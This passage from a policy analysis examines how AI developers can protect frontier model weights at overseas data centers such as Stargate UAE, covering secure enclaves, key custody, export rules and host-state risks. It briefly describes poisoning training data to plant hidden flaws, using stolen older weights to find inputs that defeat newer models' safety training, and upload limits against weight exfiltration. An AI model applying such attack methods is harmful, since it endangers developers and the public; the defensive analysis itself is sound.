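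- Enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly over a network. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.
- The racks have shielding against eavesdropping on the electrical signals that the machines give off.
- Two people with the highest of five clearance levels must be present whenever anyone is inside. Everyone else needs an escort, including outside repair crews.

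How strictly a developer has to guard the weights therefore depends on their value, whatever the chips are used for. Under these rules, calling a site "inference only" does not reduce the protection it needs. A single rack that answers a researcher's questions with a covered model needs the same protection as the hall where the model was being trained the month before. A developer could, however, train a minor model outside the enclaves.

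One kind of site may still be harder to protect than the other. A serving enclave might meet the same requirements at lower cost, but the draft has no cost estimates to show how much lower.

Inference in the draft also differs greatly from commercial serving. The enclaves belong to a wider SL5 network that has no connection to any outside network and no systems open to the public. Researchers can therefore use a covered model from an office on that network, but customers cannot use one over the web. A developer that wants to follow the draft and sell its best model online must set the threshold above that model. It has a strong commercial reason to do so, and the draft gives nobody else the power to object. The opposing view is about how to protect a top model that millions of people use, and version 0.1 leaves that question open.

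An enclave abroad would raise further problems. The draft allows the network to cover distant sites if every site meets all the requirements, but it lists how to vet non-US citizens and staff at international offices among its open questions. It also expresses doubt that private companies can vet even domestic staff well enough without a government's help. Abroad, that help might have to come from the host state, which is one of the attackers the developer worries about. The alternative is to fly in cleared staff for every shift, and the local contractors Shah and Feldman describe could enter only with an escort.

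No developer could build such a site to the full standard today because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial AI chips still lack some of the required protections. A developer that followed the draft's rule now would keep a covered model out of both a training hall in Abu Dhabi and a serving site in Malaysia. It could still send models below the threshold abroad, since they don't need an enclave.

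## Sending abroad only older, smaller or encrypted models

Without exposing its best weights in readable form, a developer can send older or smaller models abroad, or send its best model as an encrypted file and keep the key at home. Storing the encrypted file abroad is much safer than sending a lesser model, but also much less useful.

### The file abroad and the key at home

Encrypting the trillion-weight model for storage abroad takes three steps, and a fourth recovers it:

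1. A device at home generates a random key of 256 bits.
2. Software cuts the 2-terabyte file into blocks and uses the key to scramble each one. It also computes a short check value for each block.
3. The developer sends the scrambled blocks and the check values abroad and keeps the key.
4. To get the model back, software at home recomputes the check values, which reveal any block that someone has altered, and then uses the key to reverse the scrambling.

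A thief who copies the encrypted file learns only its size, and so roughly how many weights the model has. There are 2^256 possible keys (about 10^77), so a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would take about 10^51 years on average to find the right one. The thief could still delete or damage the file, so the copy abroad shouldn't be the only backup.

The thief can also keep the encrypted file and wait. If someone steals the key three years later, it will decrypt the stolen copy, even if the developer has since re-encrypted its own copy with a new key. The developer therefore has to guard the original key for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

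The key to encrypted weights is hard to guard because it is only 32 bytes long. An insider could photograph or memorize the 64 characters needed to write it out, and an outbound limit that stops a 2-terabyte transfer would let the key through. Thiergart and colleagues treat the theft of weights and the theft of cryptographic keys as one threat when they set requirements for buildings. They also want two people to approve any critical operation on a covered model.

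A developer can keep the key in a hardware module that uses it without revealing it. But an attacker who takes over an authorised account could still have the module decrypt the file, without seeing the key. Splitting the authority to decrypt helps against this. The developer might divide the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, so that one bribed employee can't open the file and losing two shares doesn't make the backup useless. Staff who live in the host state shouldn't hold any shares, because the police there could force them to hand theirs over.

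Encryption protects the weights only while the key stays at home. Suppose demand jumps in the Gulf, and the developer sends the key to 16 chips in Abu Dhabi that already have the encrypted file next to them. The storage site then becomes a serving site and exposes the weights in the same ways as any other serving site. Taking the key back later doesn't undo this, because anyone who copied the decrypted weights no longer needs it. Attested hardware could reduce the exposure by releasing the weights only inside a chip that has proved what software it runs, but this technology is still unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for weights among the field's ten most important priorities.

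A home government could check that the key stays in home custody without visiting the foreign site, because the module that holds it can log every release and an inspector can read the log at home.

Storing encrypted models abroad uses very little foreign electricity. The 2,600 checkpoints from a 54-day training run, at 2 terabytes each, total 5,200 terabytes and fit on 260 drives of 20 terabytes. At roughly 10 watts each, those drives draw 2.6 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. A five-gigawatt campus could power nearly two million such archives.

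Storing a copy of the model abroad in advance is useful for backup and quick deployment, but the time it saves is easy to overestimate because a fast link can deliver the whole model in minutes. It saves more time where the link is slow (the transfer takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second) or where security rules require someone to carry the drives by hand.

### How quickly old weights lose value

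Older or smaller models run on the foreign site in readable form, so they do use foreign power. Someone who steals one gains whatever advantage it has over the best model they could get without stealing. For a rival developer, that alternative may be its own newest model. For most others, it is the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Running a stolen model offers little benefit once an open model is as good.

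In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test favours open models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the statistical re-runs. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

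Other evidence also suggests that four months is too low. The average gap on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests), was 8 points. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading developers don't always release their best models.

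*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. It puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

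Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind the American frontier can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag was about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public. A developer deciding when old weights are safe to send abroad should probably plan for a lag of six to eight months and treat four as optimistic.

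### A six-month delay

Take a developer that releases a model in January, serves it only from home at first, and sends the weights to foreign sites in July. The thief's head start over everyone who uses free models depends on how long open models take to catch up:

| Time open models need to catch up | Head start if stolen at release | Head start if stolen six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | None |
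| 6 months | 6 months | None |
| 8 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a six-month rule would have allowed its weights abroad in August. By then, anybody could download GLM-5.2, which has similar cyber skills according to both CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and the British institute. A thief would therefore have gained little from using Opus 4.6 for hacking, but more from using it for programming. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%.

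A fixed delay before sending models abroad works worst just after a big advance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, brought one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute declined to predict whether open models would repeat it. Nobody could have known in April whether a six-month delay would give open models enough time to catch up. In CAISI's July results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

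Developers of open models might also start to release them less freely. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The restriction seems to have been short, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3 in October as the top open-weight model on cyber, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. But if Chinese developers held back their best models for a year, old American weights would keep their value for longer.

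A better rule would let weights go abroad not on a set date but once a downloadable model had matched their performance on independent tests, including tests of the skills that most worry the home government. The abandoned export rule of January 2025 had a similar provision. It exempted models trained with less computing than the most advanced published model, so the threshold rose as open models grew, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. But training computation is a poor measure of ability because methods improve so quickly.

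### What the developer gives up

During the delay, the developer can still serve foreign customers by running the new model at home and sending them the answers. Abu Dhabi is some 11,000 kilometres from Virginia, and light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip takes at least 0.11 seconds. Real cables take longer routes, so 0.2 seconds is a reasonable guess. Someone reading answers in a chat window would hardly notice, but an AI agent that makes 200 requests one after another would take about 40 seconds longer.

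The larger drawback is that serving the newest models only at home keeps their electricity demand there too. Suppose, for illustration, that models less than six months old account for 60% of foreign customers' use. The developer's home grid must then supply that 60%, and the foreign site can take over only the rest. Demand probably favours new models, so a developer short of power gets less relief than the size of the foreign campus suggests.

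Some customers, such as a government that requires its data to stay within its borders, can't use a service hosted in the developer's home country. They would get only the model that the local site runs. If the developer releases a new model every three months and waits six months before sending each one abroad, the local model is always between six and nine months old. By then, a free model may be just as good and cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

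The main commercial weakness of this approach is that the weights become nearly worthless to a thief at about the time customers no longer have much reason to pay for them. The developer can lower its prices, and some customers will pay extra for reliability or to avoid a Chinese model. A host government that expected the most advanced models in return for its land and electricity may be less willing to wait for them.

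Smaller models avoid some of this trouble, because a developer could send one like OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini abroad almost as soon as it was ready. GPT-5.4 mini was released in March 2026, and in CAISI's tests it performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was available to download in April, so stealing its weights would have put a thief only about a month ahead. A small model can still compete with free ones because customers buy it for its speed and low price rather than for leading performance. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons and more expensive on the other two, so price alone didn't rule out GPT-5.4 mini.

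For 18 days in June 2026, foreign customers of Anthropic had only older models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had barred all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company had to switch both off for everybody but kept its other models on. One customer, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government withdrew the order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records. The lawsuit shows that access to the newest model mattered to at least one customer, but 18 days is too short to show how many would leave if new models always reached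 them late.

### What a capability index leaves out

An overall index can hide a large gap in the one skill a thief may want. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but far worse at building attacks from them (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. An intelligence service that already had GLM-5.3 would still have a good reason to steal Mythos 5.

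Popularity is an even worse guide. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text answers, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead had collapsed. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models. None of these measures is in dollars or military advantage, and a lead of a few points might be worth a great deal to one buyer and nothing to another.

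Stolen weights from an old model can also help a thief attack the models that replaced it, which may share much of its architecture. The thief can take as long as they like to find inputs that defeat the old model's safety training, then try them on the newer models.

The most serious problem with sending only older models abroad is that developers can produce a new model by adding more reinforcement learning to an older one's pretrained weights. A thief who steals the older model then has the result of the expensive pretraining and, with enough skill, could add the later training stages. A developer that waits before sending a model abroad should therefore count the delay from the last release built on the same pretrained weights, which could turn six months into a year or more.

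### Work that needs no frontier weights

Some of the work behind a new model doesn't involve the developer's best weights and could run on the "subfrontier" clusters that Egan wants partner countries to host. Before pretraining, for example, developers collect an enormous amount of text, remove duplicates and filter out low-quality material. Ordinary processors do much of this. Where a model has to grade the documents, the developer can use an open-weight one, which a thief would gain nothing by copying because anyone can already download it for free.

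Reinforcement learning also needs environments for the model to practise in, such as simulated computers. The model can remain in its home country and send commands to an environment abroad, although each command then waits for a reply from another continent. Researchers also train many small models to test ideas before committing to a large training run. These experiments do need AI chips, and the small models' weights are worth almost nothing.

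All three kinds of work still expose the developer's methods. The filters reveal what the developer considers good training data. A test environment reveals the practice tasks and a record of the new model's attempts, much as a rollout site does. Small experiments may reveal the most, because their code and results show which ideas worked. Thiergart and colleagues count research code, inputs and outputs as critical assets too, so they would let AI models run research experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, but only inside the wider isolated network. By that standard, a site with no valuable weights can still need very strict protection.

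An intruder abroad could also alter training data sent home so that the model trained on it has a hidden flaw, or change an environment's scoring so that it rewards the wrong behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in an isolated area until software and people have checked it, but they concede that the best detection available can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

Spot checks would help against one form of this. Suppose a foreign site filters a billion documents and an intruder changes 1,000 of the results. If the developer repeats the filtering at home on a random 1% of the documents, the chance that it misses every altered one is:

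0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

That is about 1 in 23,000, for a hundredth of the work. The check depends on the job giving identical results each time, which simple filters do and small training experiments often don't. It also can't catch poisoned text that was already on the web before the site collected it, a problem developers also have at home.

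## The case for frontier sites abroad under American operation, and the rules behind it

A developer that sends only old models, small models and side jobs abroad makes limited use of foreign electricity. American companies building in the Gulf, however, want to run very large data centers there with the newest chips, and no published American rule limits those sites to older models. Supporters of these sites argue that who runs a site, and under what terms, matters more for security than which country it is in.

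### Why the operator might matter more than the country

The operator of a data center decides which software runs on the chips, who gets an account, how quickly flaws get fixed and where the encryption keys are kept. A hacker working from China has to find a mistake in one of these, and whether the chips are in Ohio or Abu Dhabi makes little difference. A carefully run site in Abu Dhabi could therefore be safer from such attacks than a careless one in Ohio.

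The host also has reasons not to steal the weights. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by a Washington think tank whose researchers visited the country in late 2024, describes close financial ties between the UAE and American AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was one of the first four equity investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who heads MGX, also chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser. If an Emirati agency were caught stealing OpenAI's weights, the state would damage its own investment and might lose its supply of American chips. But this deters theft only if the theft is likely to be discovered, and copying a file can go unnoticed because it leaves the original in place.

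Supporters also worry about what a refusal would do. In July 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that new export controls could stop American companies from leading the world in AI service exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). He suggested that the government expand or copy its deal with the UAE instead. A senior Microsoft executive told CSIS that once a country has built its software on American chips and cloud services, moving to Huawei becomes so difficult that the country is "locked" in.

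The CSIS researchers were skeptical, because a company with enough engineers can switch suppliers. Anthropic already runs its models on several companies' clouds, and G42 buys from several chipmakers so that its customers don't have to care whose chips they use.

There is better evidence that American pressure has changed G42's behavior. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, although much of it was already old, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed. In May 2026, the Emirati ambassador to Washington said of American technology, "We are not hedging" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). But the separation from China is incomplete. The state-owned telecoms company e& kept working with Huawei, and as of 2021 e& owned 40% of Khazna, the data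 center company that G42 controls.

The argument about China mainly supports selling chips. A country that has American chips but can't host the newest American models can still use those models over the network. It might also run free Chinese models on the chips, which is probably the most realistic way that refusing to share weights could help China. But the United States could delay sharing the weights rather than refuse. One G42 executive told CSIS that he or she could support an "N-1" policy, in which the United States would keep the newest chips to itself for a period such as six months. If G42 can accept that delay for chips, a similar delay for weights may not drive it to Chinese suppliers.

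### Stargate UAE

The main test of this approach is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that is the first phase of the five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. G42 builds the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the Emirati president's website. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are the other partners. Reuters puts the cost of this phase at $30 billion.

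American companies will operate the data centers, but Khazna, a company led by the UAE's national security adviser, is building them and will hand the capacity over to customers, much as a landlord does. The announcements leave open who will employ the guards, electricians and repair crews afterwards. If Khazna does, it will control physical access to the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle control the software.

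The Stargate UAE partners have mostly described serving models from the site. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promises AI tools for the country's government, hospitals, schools and energy industry, and nationwide access to ChatGPT. It also says the site could supply computing to people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. But OpenAI calls the wider Stargate program "frontier-scale compute capacity" and makes no promise to keep training, rollouts or unreleased models out of Abu Dhabi. The site could therefore expose model weights in the ways a serving site does, a training site does, or both.

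The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but there is no good evidence that they are operating. In August, Khazna's chief commercial officer said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He expected to hand over capacity before the end of the year. On 27 October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said that the first 200 megawatts were still expected that year and that the project's progress was unclear.

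Even this first part could hold a lot of weights. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of American policy, equates 100 megawatts with about 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In racks of 72 chips, 200 megawatts would give:

70,000 chips ÷ 72 chips per rack ≈ 972 racks

Each rack can hold the trillion-weight model, so the first two buildings would have room for nearly a thousand readable copies.

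In April 2026, the website AI in Arabia reported that the site would also train frontier models. Its article, *Stargate UAE Just Added an Air-Gapped Security Layer* (2026), describes one zone for commercial inference, another for government work and a third for training frontier models, with no connection to the internet. G42, OpenAI and Cisco do not appear to have confirmed this. A September Reuters report on plans to protect the site cites sources who discussed air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and backup power, but it doesn't mention a training zone. A developer or government shouldn't rely on the claim until one of the partners confirms it.

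If the report is right, the zone would put the most exposed kind of work in Abu Dhabi. Cutting off the internet would stop many remote attacks, but the finished weights would still have to leave the zone. AI in Arabia also describes a private fiber link between the campus and G42's headquarters. If that link reached the training zone, it would give G42, the host country's company, a direct route to the newest weights.

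### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft has been in the UAE longer than OpenAI and has said more about weights. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Smith joined G42's board. A month later, he told Reuters that a second phase of the deal could include exporting model weights, but he gave no firm date (Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, 2024).

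Smith acknowledged in the same interview that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a chip was using them, and he thought the promising methods were at least a year away. One alternative Microsoft had considered was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center for the chips and weights, with restricted access. This is similar to the Weight Enclave in the 2026 draft standard, but simpler. It would keep most of the site's workers away from the readable weights, but would offer much less protection against a government that could order somebody to open both vaults.

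The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between the companies. Microsoft (2025) says the agreement requires both to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. G42 separately adopted policies that include cybersecurity plans for training and deploying models, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024).

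If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can fine it and enforce the fine through arbitration in London. Microsoft told Reuters that it could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through Emirati courts. This is a serious threat to a company with investments abroad, and it should work well against some violations, such as renting chips to a forbidden customer. It works less well against the theft of weights, because Microsoft would have to discover the theft and prove who was responsible, and a fine would not delete the stolen copy.

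The CSIS researchers toured one G42 data center. Microsoft and G42 representatives told them that its security matched typical American commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence to the contrary. G42's documents list more than 100 controls from a US government security catalogue. Many of G42's measures looked routine to the researchers, but they couldn't judge the quality of those measures without technical details. They also asked whether commercial security in either country would be enough against a state. Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 in 2025, so a Gulf site that matches its American equivalent may still be far from able to stop a capable intelligence service.

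Frontier weights seem to be in the UAE already. In November 2025, Microsoft wrote that it was using its chips there to provide access to advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. It had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country and licenses for another 60,400. Microsoft didn't name the models or describe how it protects their weights, so an outsider can't tell whether it built the inner vault. Still, an American company already serves closed models from the Gulf, including Anthropic's, though Anthropic has announced no site of its own there.

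### The rule that would have controlled weights

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, included an export control on model weights. It created ECCN 4E091, a category covering only the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (An ECCN is the code that the US Department of Commerce gives to each type of controlled export.) A company would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, with exceptions mainly for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries.

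The framework also limited how much computing power companies could put abroad. The UAE was in the middle of three groups of countries. An American company with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. Stargate UAE would have had trouble with that limit. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the full gigawatt needs about 350,000 chips. If one company controlled them all, it would need this many equally powerful chips worldwide to stay below 7%:

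350,000 ÷ 0.07 = 5,000,000

Like Egan's limit on cluster size, the limit on chips would have done little to protect model weights. Only ECCN 4E091 dealt with weights directly, and it never took practical effect. Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. It promised a replacement, but Jeffrey Kessler, its under secretary for export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

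### The licenses of 2025

Even after the framework was dropped, older rules still required Commerce's approval for each sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Microsoft received its licenses in September 2025, under what it called stringent new safeguards. Smith called the licenses a "first step" toward licensing other American companies and possibly G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025).

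In November, Commerce licensed exports to the Gulf companies themselves. It approved 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. That was far below the 100,000 chips a year G42 had wanted. Just Security reports that Commerce required "rigorous security and reporting" in return. Deliveries were slow, and only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026.

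These chip licenses could also protect model weights. Commerce could require better locks, staff checks or network monitoring before it let the chips leave the United States, and those measures would protect any model that later ran on the chips. It could also hold back the next shipment if the buyer broke its promises. But the government has little left to withhold once a site has all the chips it needs.

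### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, Commerce replaced most of this case-by-case approval with a list. The reasons given in its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), are not about the security of weights. Commerce cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of sensitive technology. It also wanted to carry out the May 2025 AI agreement, under which the UAE promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centers.

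The rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside many of America's traditional allies. Members of this group normally face fewer export restrictions, but Commerce made an exception for AI chips. Under the terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, advanced chips still need a license unless the final recipient and every end user have approval:

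| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a license? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No end date |
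| Everyone else | No | They can apply to join the list, and Commerce has 30 days to decide |

G42 and Core42 are supposed to become American companies by the April date or apply for approval again. The rule doesn't define what "become U.S. companies" means, as Morgan Lewis points out. A new headquarters address would do very little to protect the weights. American majority ownership, with American control of the staff, might do more, although the buildings would still be under Emirati law.

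Commentators disagree about how far the rule loosens export controls. Just Security describes "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments. The law firm Morgan Lewis concludes that the rule does not generally ease exports of advanced chips to the UAE. They are considering different buyers, since an Emirati bank that wants its own cluster of advanced chips still needs a license. At Stargate UAE, though, G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list, so Just Security's description fits that site much better.

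Just Security somewhat overstates its case, even for approved companies. Other export rules still forbid certain users and uses, and Commerce granted G42's approval for a term of less than nine months. The rule also has no provision canceling the conditions on chips that had already arrived under a license. But new chips can arrive without such conditions, and the rule sets no security standard for the buildings that receive them. The American government has thus given up its best opportunity to demand protection before delivery.

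A company's weights may also be in the country even if the company isn't on the list. Anthropic isn't on it and would need a license to install its own advanced chips there, but Microsoft was already offering Anthropic's models from the UAE in 2025.

### Whether any American rule now controls weights

No general American export rule that Commerce enforces appears to require a license for the weights of a closed model. The July rule amends many categories for chips, servers and related software, but it doesn't amend ECCN 4E091 and has no provision on model weights. Parts of the 2025 framework are still in the regulations. The Federal Register text shows that these include the worldwide license requirement on chips, which Commerce enforces only for some countries and for companies whose parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

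The government can still stop a particular model by order, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It can issue such an order quickly, but it has to know about the model first. OpenAI apparently wouldn't need a license to load an unreleased model onto chips in Abu Dhabi unless the government had already ordered it to get one. Otherwise, the decision would depend on OpenAI's own security policy, its contracts and any private conditions from the government.

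American companies therefore decide how securely they use the permission. A developer could adopt the old framework's security terms voluntarily, or write stricter ones into its contract with G42. The argument about operators is strongest here, because a developer has good reason to protect weights it owns. But it has less reason to protect them as well as a government would want, since much of the damage from a stolen model could fall on other people.

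The policy may not last. Just Security expects more scrutiny if control of Congress changes, partly because Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. If a later government required licenses again, a developer could be left with a half-finished site and no chips to complete it, which would delay its work but not expose any weights.

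### Dangers to the weights and dangers to the work

Critics often list theft, seizure, Chinese customers and Iranian missiles together, but a developer needs different defenses for each:

| Event | Does it expose weights? | Does it interrupt work? |
|---|---|---|
| The host state secretly gets access through a technician or inspector | Yes | No |
| The host state openly takes over the building | Yes, if the operator can't erase them in time | Yes |
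| The host state cuts the power or blocks new equipment | No | Yes |
| The US government has less oversight of the site | Indirectly, if security gets worse | No |
| A Chinese company rents chips through the cloud | Not unless it breaks into another customer's machines | No |
| A missile or drone hits the site | Rarely | Yes, perhaps for months |

The Chinese customer in the table is a serious problem for American export policy because it gets remote access to computing power that the United States wants to deny it. Just Security argues that the July rule removes limits on this kind of access. But a customer that trains its own model in Abu Dhabi doesn't automatically get anyone else's weights.

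### What the host state can do

Secret access is the hardest danger for supporters of American operation to answer, because the UAE has a history of the kind of domestic state hacking that RAND warns about. CSIS cites a *Wired* investigation into how the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a firm it controlled, covertly hacked and surveilled people for years, including journalists and human rights activists. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. G42, which is building Stargate UAE, may have changed since then, but it probably employs, or has employed, people who know how to break into computers for the state.

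The state can also enter the building openly and legally. In November 2026, the UAE's head of cybersecurity, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, called data centers critical national infrastructure that must be secured "as sovereign assets", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He wanted protection to cover electrical substations, cables and every supplier with remote access to a site's systems. An American operator that manages its Abu Dhabi chips from California could be one of those suppliers.

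His speech did not create a new law, and much of what he described would help. Emirati guards and cyber specialists could keep out Iranian saboteurs and Chinese hackers. But to do this well, they would need plans of the building, records of its network traffic and perhaps permission to enter the halls, all of which would also be useful for stealing weights. The developer would have to decide which inspections to accept from a government that can also refuse it electricity.

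An American operator can refuse an Emirati demand for access to the weights, but its employees in the UAE are subject to Emirati law. Microsoft has almost 1,000 full-time employees and related staff there, from 40 nationalities. Many of them presumably need the state's permission to live in the country, and the police can question or detain any of them. A company can limit this danger by giving local staff no way to read the weights and by requiring two people in the United States to approve any action that would give them access. Those rules would also have to cover repairs, since a technician who replaces a broken server may handle a machine that held readable weights minutes earlier.

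Open seizure has limited appeal for the host, because the arrival of soldiers would give the operator some warning and a chance to switch off the machines remotely. Chip memory loses its contents within seconds or minutes of a power cut, and encrypted files are useless without the key. The UAE would have seized an expensive building, lost its supply of American chips and perhaps gained no weights. Remote shutdown works only if the operator can still send the command after the host has cut the cables. A better design would have the machines erase the weights automatically if they lost contact with the operator for too long, although an ordinary network failure could then stop the service too.

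Just Security also argues that the American government now has less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf, which could make theft harder to prevent. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE to monitor trade in sensitive goods. An officer can detect a missing rack by counting chips, but the count won't show whether someone has copied the model weights.

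### The Iranian strikes of 2026

After the damage to Amazon's three data centers in March 2026, its cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters. Iranian missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Khazna's chief commercial officer told Khaleej Times that the company's existing data centers kept running throughout and that work on the new campus had continued without delivery delays.

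Stargate UAE is an obvious target. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that they said showed its location, and two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. In October, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could be targets if the fighting resumed, The National reports.

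A strike by itself is a poor way to steal a model. It destroys some machines and cuts power to others, which clears the readable weights from their memory. Surviving disks are unreadable if the developer encrypted them. No public report suggests that anyone took model weights from the damaged Amazon sites.

The days after a strike are more dangerous for the weights than the explosion itself. Guards may have left while some machines are still running. Firefighters, engineers and contractors need to get in quickly, perhaps through holes in the walls, and nobody has time to check them all. Damaged servers may go to a repair shop outside the secure area. A developer can protect the weights by erasing them from every machine before evacuating the building and reloading them only after its own staff have inspected the site.

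The UAE's plans for stronger buildings would mainly help prevent interruptions. Officials are considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Thick rock stops missiles. An underground hall with few entrances is also easier to guard, but it is no safer from the host state, which can still decide who enters.

Preparing for strikes can also expose more copies of the weights. To keep its service running when one site goes down, the developer needs another site that already has the model or can load it immediately. A second site in the Gulf would put more readable copies within a host state's reach, and Iran could attack both sites on the same night. Spare chips in the United States avoid both problems, but they need electricity, which the developer went abroad to find.

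## Whether a serving site can be kept from leaking its weights

No general U.S. rule sets a security standard for a Gulf data center that serves a frontier model, so the developer has to arrange the protection itself. Its two main tools are a limit on outbound data, which slows a thief trying to send the weights out over the network, and confidential computing, which keeps the people who run the machines from reading what is on them. These tools guard against different thieves, and a host state that controls the building can get around parts of both.

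### A cap on what leaves the site

Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed limiting outbound data to protect AI models. Model weights are much larger than most secrets organisations protect, such as emails and source code, so a low enough cap might keep the weights in even if an attacker controlled every inference server. Customers would still get their answers.

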